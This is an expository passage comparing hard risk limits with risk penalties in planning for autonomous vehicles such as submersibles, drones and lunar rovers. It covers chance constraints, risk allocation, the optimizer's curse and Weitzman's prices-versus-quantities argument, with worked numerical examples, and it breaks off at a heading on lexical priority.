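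Faults are more common than losses, so engineers can use them to check parts of the estimate sooner. After each campaign, they can compare the number of faults, and the distances at which they appeared, with those assumed in the survival curve. They can't check the experts' probabilities in the same way, because a fault that Autosub3 survives in open water doesn't show what would have happened under the ice.

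## What does a planner that maximises yield do with a risk limit?

The engineers who planned Autosub3's campaign lengthened each trial run only until the estimated risk of loss fell to the director's limit. Planning software treats a limit in much the same way. A *planner* is a program that searches possible routes or schedules for the best one. If it maximises mission yield under a risk limit, and accepting more risk allows more yield, its best plan has a risk exactly at the limit, because any safer plan could be improved by taking a little more risk.

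The lake-bed submersible shows how this can reduce net value. Under the marginal rule, the crew bring it up after 10 hours, with a 4.9% chance of losing it. A planner told to collect as much data as possible while keeping the chance of loss to 10% or less would leave it down for about 14.5 hours, when the chance reaches 10%. The expected yield rises from 98 to 140, but the expected net value falls from 49.6 to 40.2, because the planner's objective leaves out the value of the vehicle. The planner runs the full 10% risk on every dive, even if the owner meant 10% as a worst case. If the planner also subtracted the expected loss of the vehicle's value, it would stop at 10 hours and the limit would have no effect.

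*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) describes the same tendency in route planning. In its example, a small automated aircraft carries a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, past a no-fly zone and a storm. The shortest route passes so close to both that a slight gust could push the aircraft into either. The passenger therefore sets a limit of 0.001% on the risk of entering the storm or the zone. A hard limit on a probability, like this one, is called a *chance constraint*.

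If a plan's estimated risk equals the limit, any underestimate means that its true risk exceeds the limit. When estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, this happens to about half of such plans. Small errors matter much less under the marginal rule, where bringing the submersible up an hour early or late loses only about half a unit of value.

### Dividing the risk among the parts of a mission

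A planner with a risk limit for the whole mission still has to choose where the vehicle should take its risks. Ono, Williams and Blackmore use *risk allocation*, in which the planner gives each step its own limit and chooses those limits along with the route. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So if the steps' limits add up to 1%, the risk of the whole mission is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are related.

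Some earlier planners gave every step an equal share of the allowed risk, which is more cautious than necessary. If the shares can vary, an aircraft can pass close to an obstacle where going around would take a long time, and stay well clear where a detour is short. For example, an aircraft whose sideways position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres needs a gap of about 23 metres to keep the risk of hitting a wall at 1%, and about 31 metres to keep it at 0.1%.

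Suppose a mission has two legs. A risk of r₁ percent on the first leg yields 2√r₁, and a risk of r₂ percent on the second yields √r₂. The limit is r₁ + r₂ = 1. The last two columns of the table give the rate at which each leg's yield rises per percentage point of risk.

| Risk on first leg | Risk on second leg | Total yield | Rate on first leg | Rate on second leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
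| 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.21 | 1.05 | 1.58 |

With an even split, a little extra risk adds twice as much yield on the first leg as on the second, so the planner should shift risk to the first leg. It should stop at 0.8% and 0.2%, where the yield added per unit of extra risk is 1.12 on both legs. That split yields about 5% more than the even one. The shared rate of 1.12 is the shadow price of the mission's risk limit, because raising the limit slightly would add yield at that rate on either leg.

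The best split of risk gains more over an even split when the legs differ more. With ten legs, if risk on one is ten times as productive as on each of the others, the best split yields 74% more than an even one.

In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram apply a single risk limit to a whole Mars mission. They divide the landing and the drive that follows into four stages, and look for the manoeuvres that minimise the rover's driving while keeping the total probability of failure below a chosen bound.

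Adding up the risks overstates the total, though usually not by much. If the failures on the two legs are independent, risks of 0.8% and 0.2% give a total of 0.9984% instead of 1%. The overstatement is greater when failures tend to happen together. If an aircraft has a 0.1% chance of meeting a storm and would then be inside it for ten steps, a planner that adds up the risk at each step counts the 0.1% risk as 1%.

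### Why a mission-wide limit is hard to compute

Sun and colleagues found their abort policy using *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the mission. This method assumes that the best action at any point depends only on the vehicle's situation at that point, which is no longer true when a risk limit applies to the whole mission.

Suppose a drone has a 2% limit on the risk of being lost over its whole flight, and is equally likely to meet calm or windy weather halfway. Finishing the job carries no risk in calm weather and a 4% risk in wind. A plan to finish either way has a total risk of 2%, so the planner accepts it. Now suppose calm weather would also let the drone visit an extra site at a risk of 1%. Adding that visit to the plan raises the total risk to 2.5%, which is over the limit. Whether the drone may finish its job in wind therefore depends on what it would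 have done in calm weather, and a table of the best action for each situation can't take this into account.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, get around the problem by limiting the sum of the risks at each step, which by Boole's inequality also limits the total. They then put a price λ on risk and find the right price by trial:

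1. Pick a value for λ and add it to the plan's cost each time the vehicle enters a forbidden state.
2. Find the cheapest policy by ordinary dynamic programming.
3. Add up that policy's risk.
4. Raise λ if the risk is above the limit, lower it if the risk is below, and repeat.

The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds, even in a simulated Mars landing with four million possible states at each time step. (An owner could also fix the price and drop the limit, which is a separate dispute.)

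Penalising the loss of the system may not produce the best plan that meets a risk limit. For the ten-component system, the best way to meet a 65% survival requirement was to abort at the third failure, but no penalty leads to that threshold. Raising the penalty until the system met the requirement would lead to aborting at the first failure, which cuts the chance of completing the mission from 29% to under 2%.

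*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) shows why ordinary dynamic programming can handle a penalty that rises linearly with the mission's risk but not a limit on that risk. The method works backwards, averaging over what might happen next, and this averaging preserves a linear penalty. It doesn't preserve a limit, which is equivalent to a penalty that is zero up to the permitted risk and infinite above it. Wang and Gros prove that an exact solution still exists if the planner tracks an extra variable along with the vehicle's state, but that variable is a function, which makes the computation much harder.

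Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, instead measure risk with quantities such as the average cost in the worst few percent of cases. They build these measures up one step at a time so that the backward method can use them. If two plans are identical up to some point and the first is at least as good from then on, these measures never rank the first plan lower at the start. The method gives a bound on the best achievable cost and a workable policy, but not necessarily the best policy. It also doesn't directly limit the probability of loss, which is usually the figure an owner sets.

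### A budget that starts again on every leg

Limits on single steps are much easier to compute, but the risks they allow can add up to a high total over a long mission. If a vehicle is allowed a 1% risk of loss on each of 100 legs and uses all of it, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its chance of loss is about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the limit on each leg would have to be about 0.01%.

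Frequent replanning can have the same effect. Many planners look only a short way ahead, carry out the first part of the plan and then plan again. Suppose a drone's planner allows a 1% risk of loss over the next ten minutes, and the drone takes the full 1% in each of the twelve ten-minute periods of a two-hour flight. Its chance of being lost during the flight is then 11%. Wang and Gros knew of no planner of this kind that strictly guaranteed a mission-wide limit.

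The same thing can happen across a fleet. According to Ono, Pavone and colleagues, NASA's controllers decided whether to correct a Mars rover's course before landing by checking that the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. If each rover had arrived exactly at its threshold and the risks were independent, the probability of landing both safely would have been about 87%.

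Giving each leg a fresh risk allowance is sometimes reasonable. Under the marginal rule, a leg with a 1% risk is worth flying whenever its yield is more than 1% of the loss. An owner who applies this rule to 100 legs can accept a 63% chance of losing the vehicle, because it will complete about 63 legs on average. But it is a mistake to promise a 1% risk for the whole campaign and then allow 1% on each leg. To keep that promise, the planner has to deduct each leg's risk from the budget, even after the vehicle comes back safely.

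### A lunar rover that keeps a way back

Some craters near the Moon's south pole contain areas that never receive sunlight and may hold water ice. A solar-powered rover can drive into these areas on its battery, but it has to return to sunlight before the battery runs out. Stopping doesn't make it safe, because a stationary rover still uses power. The sun is so low that shadows also move across the ground outside the crater, so a delay can make the rover miss its chance to recharge.

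In *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023) calculate a *recovery policy*. For every combination of place, time and battery charge, it gives the action that minimises the rover's chance of failing to reach a safe place with enough charge to survive there. They assume that random faults delay the rover by a fixed number of hours. Ordinary dynamic programming is enough to calculate the policy because survival is the only goal.

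A year later, *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) added scientific targets. Its planner looks for a route through as many targets as possible, in a fixed order. For each point where a fault could occur, it looks up the risk of escaping from there, multiplies it by the chance of the fault, and adds the result to the route's risk. If no route through all the targets meets the risk limit, the planner drops the last target and tries again. After a real fault, it looks for a new route, and if none is safe enough, the rover follows the recovery policy to safety.

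The planner was tested on maps of Cabeus Crater, with five targets, an average of one fault per 5 km and a ten-hour delay for each fault.

| | Plan without a risk limit | Plan with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 53.4 hours | 55.9 hours |
| Highest estimated risk along the route | 23% | 1.7% |

The safer route is only about half a kilometre longer, and it keeps the rover in sunlight for slightly more time and close to safety when it matters. The extra distance is small because the first planner minimised driving time without accounting for faults, so most of its risk brought no benefit. Along the risk-yield frontier, where no option is better on both counts, reducing risk always reduces yield.

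In 10,000 simulated missions, the rover collected an average reward of 2.77, with one point for each target and a tiny deduction for every other action. It failed to reach safety 1.5% of the time. Lamarre and colleagues ran the same test on the method by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, which took two hours to compute, compared with half an hour for the first method. The average reward was 2.79, and the rover failed to reach safety 0.8% of the time. The difference in reward is probably due to chance, but the difference in risk is too large to be. The faster planner therefore used more of the risk budget for no clear gain in reward.

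The quicker planner also resets the 2% risk limit each time the rover makes a new plan. Suppose the first plan has a 20% chance of a fault at a point where the risk of loss is 10%, and a 60% chance of a fault somewhere harmless. Its total risk is 2%, which is within the limit. But if the rover responds to a harmless fault with a new plan that carries a 2% risk, the mission's risk becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 3.2%. The total risk stayed below 2% in the simulated missions, but the method doesn't guarantee this for other missions.

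### Why the safest-looking route is riskier than it looks

Suppose a planner compares 100 routes that each carry a 5% risk, and its risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the route whose risk it underestimates most, and its estimate for that route will be about 2.5%.

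Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens in decisions generally. If someone takes estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. A more thorough search makes the error larger.

| Routes compared, all with a true risk of 5% | Average estimate for the safest-looking route |
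|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |

Neighbouring routes usually share some of their errors, so 1,000 similar routes may behave more like ten independent ones. The effect is also weaker if the routes truly differ. Smith and Winkler confirmed in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

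A planner that maximises yield under a risk limit can choose a route whose risk it has underestimated, just as a planner that looks for the safest route can. All of the 100 routes carry a 5% risk, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will appear to meet a 3% limit. If the routes with the highest yield tend to be the most dangerous, the highest-yield route that appears to meet the limit is especially likely to be one whose risk the planner has underestimated.

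### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give the planner a stricter limit than the real one. The more routes it considers, the stricter that limit has to be. Suppose the real limit is 5% and every route's true risk is just above it. To keep the chance of approving a bad route to 5%, the planner should reject any estimate above 3.4% if it considers one route, and above 1.7% if it considers 100. The 1.7% cut-off would also reject about nine in ten routes whose true risk is only 3%. In the two-leg example, halving the risk budget to allow for error would reduce the yield by 29%.

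A planner can also use cautious estimates. Lamarre and colleagues round time and battery charge to a grid to make their calculation manageable. They always round the charge down. Arriving later can be better or worse, depending on the shadows, so they try both the earlier and the later grid time and use the more dangerous one. In tests from 100 starting points, with a million simulated drives from each, this method never understated the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, while two common rounding methods sometimes did.

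The calculation can be too cautious. In a later test, the calculated risk was between 8.5% and 9.9% for eight combinations of departure time and rover speed, but the rover failed on only 0.8% to 4.6% of simulated drives. A mission planner using a 10% limit would often have the rover leave earlier, or with more charge, than it needed to.

This overestimate of risk can also distort comparisons, because rounding errors build up with each step of the plan. For the earliest departure, the estimated risk was 0.4% for a rover driving at 0.05 metres per second and 7.0% for one driving twice as fast. The failure rate in simulation was 0.0% for both, so a planner with a 5% limit would have rejected the faster rover unnecessarily.

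*Shrinkage* corrects for selection more directly by moving each estimate towards the average for similar routes. If the true risks have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of σ, the corrected risk is

μ + (x − μ)·τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With μ at 5% and both standard deviations at one percentage point, an estimate of 2.5% becomes 3.75%. If all the routes are equally dangerous, τ is zero and every estimate becomes the correct value, 5%.

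Shrinkage can change which route looks safer. Suppose τ is one point. The planner estimates a 2% risk for an unfamiliar route, with an error of two points, and a 3% risk for a well-mapped one, with an error of half a point. The corrected risks are 4.4% and 3.4%, so the well-mapped route is the better choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler use this kind of correction, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that the blogger's own paper, published a year after theirs, does too.

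Shrinkage reduces yield when a route is exceptionally safe. If τ and σ are both one point, a route whose true and estimated risks are both 2% has a corrected risk of 3.5%, and a planner with a 3% limit will reject it. The correction also needs a believable average, which is hard to find for the first rover to enter a particular crater.

If the errors come from random variation between simulated runs, the planner can simulate the chosen route again with new random numbers. This takes more computing time but doesn't reduce yield. The new estimate has no selection error unless the planner keeps working down its list until a route passes.

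A second simulation can't correct an assumption that it shares with the first, such as the fault rate. Lamarre and colleagues point out that this rate is hard to predict for another planet or moon. Suppose a rover is lost if it has two or more faults on a stretch where the planner expects 0.2 faults on average. The planner calculates a risk of 1.8%, which is within a 2% limit. If faults are twice as common as the planner assumes, the risk is 6.2%.

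## Should a safety veto be a limit or a penalty?

A planner can take account of risk in two ways. Let V be a plan's expected yield and R its probability of losing the vehicle. If the owner sets a limit δ, the planner has to

maximise V, subject to R ≤ δ

If the owner sets a penalty λ for each unit of risk, the planner has to

maximise V − λR

The limit is a hard constraint, so the planner rejects any plan that breaks it, whatever the yield. The penalty is soft, because enough yield can outweigh any risk. The director who authorised Autosub3's campaign set a limit. The marginal rule for the lake-bed submersible is a penalty, with λ equal to the loss L. An engineer can build a safety veto in either form, so that it stops the vehicle when the risk exceeds δ or when the remaining yield is worth less than λ times the risk.

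### When both forms give the same plan

For the submersible, the two forms are interchangeable. Its seals wear, so each extra percentage point of risk buys less mapping than the last.

| Length of dive | Risk of loss | Expected yield | Yield per extra percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.2% | 49.8 | 20.0 |
| 10 hours | 4.9% | 98.4 | 10.0 |
| 14.5 hours | 10.0% | 140 | 6.9 |
| 20 hours | 18.1% | 187.4 | 5.0 |

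On a graph of yield against risk, these dives lie on a *concave* curve, one that keeps getting flatter. A planner with a 10% limit chooses the 14.5-hour dive. So does a planner that subtracts 6.9 units of yield for each percentage point of risk, because each extra point adds more than 6.9 units before 14.5 hours and less afterwards. This matching penalty is the limit's shadow price, and the correspondence between limits and prices is called *duality*. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state more generally that for problems with this kind of curvature, if the limit has a shadow price, the best plan under the limit is also a best plan under a penalty set at that price.

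### Three routes and no price for the middle one

Suppose a drone can stay home or take one of two routes, with the following risks and yields. The last three columns give V − λR for different values of λ, the penalty per percentage point of risk.

| Option | Risk | Yield | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle route | 5% | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
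| Far route | 10% | 10 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The middle route never has the highest score. It beats staying at home only if λ is below 0.8, and it beats the far route only if λ is above 1.2. As λ rises past 1, the planner switches straight from the far route to staying at home, whereas a planner with a 5% limit takes the middle route.

The difficulty arises because the second five points of risk add more yield than the first five, so yield curves upward as risk increases. This can easily happen with real vehicles. The submersible with badly fitted seals faces most of its danger in the first two hours, after which each unit of risk allows ten times as much mapping as before. If its battery lasts 20 hours, a planner with a fixed penalty either keeps it on deck or sends it down for the full 20. A planner with a 5% limit brings it up after about 7.7 hours, which no fixed penalty would do. The ten-component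 system has the same problem, so no penalty makes it abort at the third failure.

Setting the penalty equal to the shadow price doesn't fix this. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of choices in which the limit does have a shadow price, but using that price as the penalty still leads to one end of the range or the other. They point out that checking for this failure requires knowing the shape of the trade-off near the limit, which means first solving the problem with the limit.

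Mathematicians have known about the gap since the 1960s. In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, Everett (1963) showed that an analyst can use penalties of this kind with any objective and any set of options. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. If a plan has the highest V − λR, no other plan can have more yield without more risk, because it would have scored higher. But Everett acknowledged that the method may find no solution for a particular limit. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* replied that in some simple cases there seemed to be no way to combine the method's answers into even a rough solution.

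A penalty that rises faster than the risk can lead the planner to choose the middle route. If the planner subtracts 0.1 × R² instead, with R in percentage points, the middle route scores 1.5, while the far route and staying at home both score 0. This makes the best route harder to compute, because ordinary dynamic programming relies on the penalty being proportional to the mission's risk.

### Tossing a coin between the outer two

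The owner could also toss a coin, sending the drone on the far route for heads and keeping it at home for tails. The average yield is 5 and the overall risk is 5%, so the toss meets the limit and yields one unit more than the middle route on average. If the owner allows lotteries like this, every limit again has a matching penalty, because mixing two options fills in the straight line between them on the graph.

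Some of the mathematics assumes that such mixing is allowed. Ahmadi and colleagues show that their method's bound becomes exact when a rover's objective and risks are both averages over all possible outcomes. A calculation with penalties then gives the same value as one with limits. In the three-route example, the calculation with penalties gives a value of 5 for a 5% limit. Only the coin toss achieves this, because the best single route within the limit yields 4.

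The operator of a large fleet has little reason to object to the toss. Over 100 tosses, it loses five drones on average, the same as 100 flights on the middle route, but yields 500 units instead of 400. An inspector who checks each flight plan against the 5% limit would object, because half the drones would set off with a 10% risk. Someone who lives under the far route could object too, since keeping the drone at home on other nights doesn't make it safer when it flies. Even an owner who agreed to the toss might want to back out when the coin lands heads.

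Planners already average risk in this way when the uncertainty comes from the weather. The drone with a 2% limit over its whole flight could accept a 4% risk in wind because it had no risk in calm air. Anyone who rejects the coin toss because the risk is too high on the day should reject that plan too. To rule out both, the owner has to apply the limit to the risk after the coin has landed or the wind is known.

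### Charging only for the excess

A penalty can also reproduce a limit if it applies only to risk above the limit. With δ = 5% and a penalty of ρ for each percentage point of excess, the far route scores 10 − 5ρ and the middle route, which has no excess, scores 4. The planner takes the middle route whenever ρ is greater than 1.2. This is an *exact penalty*, which *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) defines as one that gives the same best value and solutions as the original limit. Ramirez and colleagues limit their criticism to fixed penalties on the risk itself and exclude penalties on violations.

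For a problem like the submersible's, a penalty proportional to the excess over the limit must be larger than the shadow price to enforce the limit exactly. With a 10% limit, any penalty above 6.9 per percentage point stops the dive at 14.5 hours. A penalty on the square of the excess lets the submersible go over the limit, because the penalty for a small excess is close to zero. If the penalty is 10 times the square of the excess in percentage points, the submersible exceeds the limit by about a third of a point. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) combines the two kinds of penalty, which enforces the limit exactly if the proportional part is large enough.

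Engineers use these penalties mainly because a vehicle sometimes can't meet its limits. Many vehicles steer by planning a short way ahead and replanning often, a method called *model predictive control*. If a gust pushes a drone so close to a wall that every manoeuvre breaks the safety margin, a controller that treats the margin as a hard limit has no permitted plan. As *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains, the controller then can't issue any command, and a backup controller has to take over.

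The usual remedy is a *slack variable*, s, which measures how far the plan exceeds the limit. The planner has to

maximise V − ρs, subject to R ≤ δ + s and s ≥ 0

There is now always a plan, and if ρ is large enough, s stays at zero whenever the vehicle can meet the limit. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) treats the edge of the race track this way. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses one slack variable at each time step, so the penalty depends on the worst violation at that step. A separate variable for each limit would allow different weights but take more computing. Some limits, such as a cap on how quickly the controller changes its commands, can stay hard because the vehicle can always obey them.

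The size of ρ matters much more once the vehicle can't meet the limit. Suppose a storm leaves the drone with three options, all with a risk above its 5% limit.

| Option | Risk | Yield | Score, ρ = 1 | Score, ρ = 2 | Score, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land at once | 7% | 0 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| Finish the nearest job | 8% | 3 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Finish every job | 12% | 9 | 2 | −5 | −19 |

A penalty of 2 was enough to enforce the limit among the three routes, but here it lets the drone take an extra percentage point of risk for three units of yield. The drone lands at once only if ρ is above 3. An engineer who wants the safest option in every emergency could instead use a two-step rule that applies the limit first and, if no plan meets it, chooses the plan with the least risk regardless of yield. The lunar rover's recovery policy works this way.

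A finite penalty can also fail if the engineer underestimates the yield. If the far route's yield rises from 10 to 20, a penalty of 2 per percentage point gives it a score of 10, and the drone breaks the limit to collect it. A larger penalty reduces that danger, but according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, a penalty can be too large as well as too small. With a penalty of 1,000, for instance, the drone in the storm would give up three units of yield to avoid a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, which is probably smaller than the error in its risk estimate.

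### When the owner can't predict the yield

So far we have assumed that the owner knows how much yield each level of risk would bring. If the owner has to set δ or λ before knowing this, the limit and the penalty give different results even when the graph of yield against risk is concave.

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asking whether a government should control pollution by taxing it or by setting a maximum. The government has to set the level of either before firms learn what cleaning up costs. A tax fixes what firms will pay to avoid the last unit of pollution but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a maximum fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman found that the maximum does better when the benefit of extra clean air changes more steeply than its cost.

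Weitzman did not write about vehicles, but the same reasoning can apply to them. Risk corresponds to pollution, the owner to the government, and the planner to the firm. The *marginal yield* is the yield from one more percentage point of risk, and the *marginal harm* is the expected harm from that point. A limit does better than a penalty when marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal yield falls.

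For example, suppose marginal yield averages 10 − R, with R the risk in percentage points. It is 2 higher on good days and 2 lower on poor days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The planner has information on which kind of day it is, but the owner doesn't. At a 5% risk, marginal harm is 5, equal to average marginal yield, so the owner's best limit is 5% and best penalty is 5 per percentage point. Under the limit, the vehicle takes a 5% risk every day. Under the penalty, it takes a 7% risk on good days and 3% on poor ones. The table compares both with the ideal risk for each kind of day.

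| Rise in marginal harm per point of risk | Ideal risk, good day | Ideal risk, poor day | Average value lost with the penalty | Average value lost with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Weitzman's formula gives the penalty's advantage over the limit as

Δ = σ²(b − m)/(2b²)

where σ² is the variance of marginal yield (4 in this example), b is how fast marginal yield falls (1), and m is how fast marginal harm rises. The three rows give 2, 0 and −4.

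If the only harm is the loss of the vehicle, the expected harm is L × R. Each extra point of risk then adds the same amount of harm, so m is zero, which favours a penalty. Marginal harm might rise if the riskiest plans also lead to the worst crashes, or if a regulator would ground the whole fleet after a certain number of losses. Weitzman's example of a sudden change is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

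The formula also shows that when b is close to zero, a tiny error in λ has a huge effect on the risk the vehicle takes. The submersible with a constant hazard rate of 0.005 per hour is an extreme case, because every point of risk yields 20 units of mapping. It stays down until the battery runs out if the penalty is 19.9, but never dives if the penalty is 20.1. A 5% limit brings it up after about ten hours.

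These results depend on several assumptions:

- Marginal yield and marginal harm are close to straight lines over the range that matters, and the uncertainty is fairly small.
- The owner sets one fixed number and can't revise it from day to day.
- The planner knows the true marginal yield and measures risk correctly.
- Surprises in yield are unrelated to surprises in harm.

The last assumption may fail for a delivery drone. During a street festival, the drone could have more orders than usual and more people beneath it. A penalty would let it take extra risk when a crash would do the most harm. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favours a fixed quantity, which here means a limit.

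An owner can also use both forms together. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantities must do at least as well as either instrument alone, and he traces this insight to Roberts and Spence (1976). In the bottom row of the table, a penalty of 3.5 per point holds the vehicle to the ideal risk of 4.5% on poor days, and a 5.5% limit holds it to the ideal risk of 5.5% on good days. The combination matches the ideal exactly only because the example has just two kinds of day.

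### An experiment with robots mapping hazards

*When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares a penalty with a limit in simulation. A robot explores a 15-by-15 grid in which some squares contain hidden hazards that can destroy it. It learns about a square only by entering it, and its sensor is sometimes wrong. It can also break down for mechanical reasons. If it is lost, the rest of its route goes unobserved and the next deployment starts from base. Each run has 40 deployments.

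Srivastava and colleagues kept the planner, the sensor and the method for updating the map the same, and changed only the objective. One version maximised the information it expected to gain. Another subtracted 2 units of information times the probability that a hazard would destroy the robot. A third maximised information but rejected any route with more than a 35% probability of such a loss. Information here means the fall in uncertainty about the whole map, measured in nats. (Settling a question with even odds gains about 0.69 nats.)

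| Objective | Information gained | Robots lost | Lost to hazards | Lost to malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 41.72 | 21.21 | 14.62 | 7.36 |
| Penalty of 2 | 38.90 | 16.22 | 8.00 | 8.55 |
| Limit of 35% | 8.18 | 9.96 | 1.27 | 8.76 |

The penalty saved five robots per run and gave up 7% of the information. The limit saved about six more but gave up most of the remaining information. Nearly all the robots lost under the limit broke down mechanically, a risk the limit didn't cover.

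The limit was much stricter than the penalty here, so these figures don't show that penalties are better than limits in general. Dividing the planner's total estimated hazard risk by the 40 deployments gives an average of 53% per deployment under the penalty and 13% under the limit. A fair test would compare a penalty and a limit that lose the same number of robots.

It is still surprising that a planner allowed a 35% risk used only 13% on average. One possible reason is that most routes into unexplored squares already looked too dangerous. Srivastava and colleagues calculate a route's risk as

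R = 1 − Π(1 − bℓ)

where b is the robot's current probability that a square contains a hazard, ℓ is the chance that the hazard would destroy it, and the product covers every square on the route. In these tests ℓ was 0.7 and about a tenth of the squares were hazardous. If the robot had started with the correct figure of 10% for every square, a route through eight unexplored squares would have had a 44% risk, and the robot could have entered at most five at a time. If it had started with even odds, a common way to represent ignorance, one unexplored square would have used up the whole 35%.

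This explanation is an inference, because Srivastava and colleagues don't give the robot's starting beliefs. Their results suggest that the robot was too pessimistic. Under the limit, it expected hazards to destroy 5.2 robots per run, but they destroyed 1.27. With no risk term, it expected to lose 31 but lost under 15. Malfunctions that cut routes short before the robot reached a hazard probably explain only part of the gap.

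A robot that overestimates risk can't easily correct its mistake under a limit, because it has to enter a square to find out that the square is safe, and the limit keeps it out. Under a penalty, it can enter if it expects to learn enough, and then use what it learns on later deployments. Srivastava and colleagues found that strict risk settings could stop exploration altogether, leaving the robot near its base or without any permitted route.

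The 35% limit was a poor choice for an owner who cares only about the total number of robots lost and the total information gained. If losses and information build up steadily, using the penalty and stopping after about 25 deployments would have lost about ten robots, as the limit did, but gained about 24 nats of information instead of 8.

All these results come from one simulated setting in which a new robot is always available. In a second round of tests, with other hazard layouts and levels of danger, the penalty again reduced the number of robots lost, from 19.94 to 15.20, with only 6% less information. The combined results for that round don't include a limit.

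### What the owner has to know in advance

To use a penalty, the owner needs to know λ, which is the cost of losing the vehicle in units of yield. To use a limit, the owner needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues prefer limits when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. Their example comes from machine learning, where the aim was to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs. (Methods that adjust the penalty during training avoid this search.)

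The complaint applies less to a vehicle. If the only thing at stake is a submersible worth 1,000 units of mapping, then λ is 1,000, and the owner needs no other information to set it. The right limit also depends on the hazard curve and the value of the maps. Suppose the owner correctly calculates that the best dive carries a 4.9% risk, makes that the limit, and then sends the submersible to a lake where each hour of mapping is worth half as much. Under the limit, it still stays down for ten hours, for a net value of 0.4, whereas with λ at 1,000 it comes up after five, for a net value of 12.5.

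An error in the owner's number does less harm with a limit than with a penalty. The table shows the effect of a twofold error in the original lake example.

| Setting | Dive | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct penalty or limit | 10 hours | 49.6 |
| Penalty half what it should be | 20 hours | 6.2 |
| Penalty twice what it should be | 5 hours | 37.4 |
| Limit half what it should be | 7.0 hours | 45.3 |
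| Limit twice what it should be | 14.3 hours | 41.0 |

Halving the penalty doubles the length of the dive, but doubling the limit extends it by less than half. This is because the submersible's hazard rises steadily, and the result could be different for a vehicle with another hazard curve.

Weitzman argued that, in principle, finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity. This holds for an owner who wants the best plan, since the best limit follows from λ, the hazard curve and the value of the work. But someone may set a limit for other reasons, such as a promise to people on the ground, and the moral case for refusing to trade their safety against yield doesn't depend on this calculation.

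Ramirez and colleagues also point out that other people can check a limit. The claim that the risk of loss is at most 5% is either true or false, and raising the figure to 8% is a visible change. Lowering a penalty relaxes safety just as much but can look like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty suits a quantity with no clear threshold, where a limit would draw too sharp a line between, for example, risks of 4.9% and 5.1%.

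An owner can test a limit by computing its shadow price, which is the mission value gained per unit of extra risk allowed. For the submersible with a 10% limit, the shadow price is 6.9 units of mapping per percentage point, which implies valuing the vehicle at about 690 units. If the vehicle is actually worth 1,000 units, the limit is too loose. The test doesn't work for the drone with three routes, because raising its limit from 5% to 6% gains nothing, while raising it to 10% gains six units.

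## Can a safety rule be absolute when every action carries some risk?

An owner who sets a limit or a penalty has to put a number on how much risk a given amount of work is worth. An owner might try to avoid that decision by telling the vehicle to always put safety first and to consider yield only when two plans are equally safe. Philosophers call this *lexical priority* because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

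### The continuity axiom

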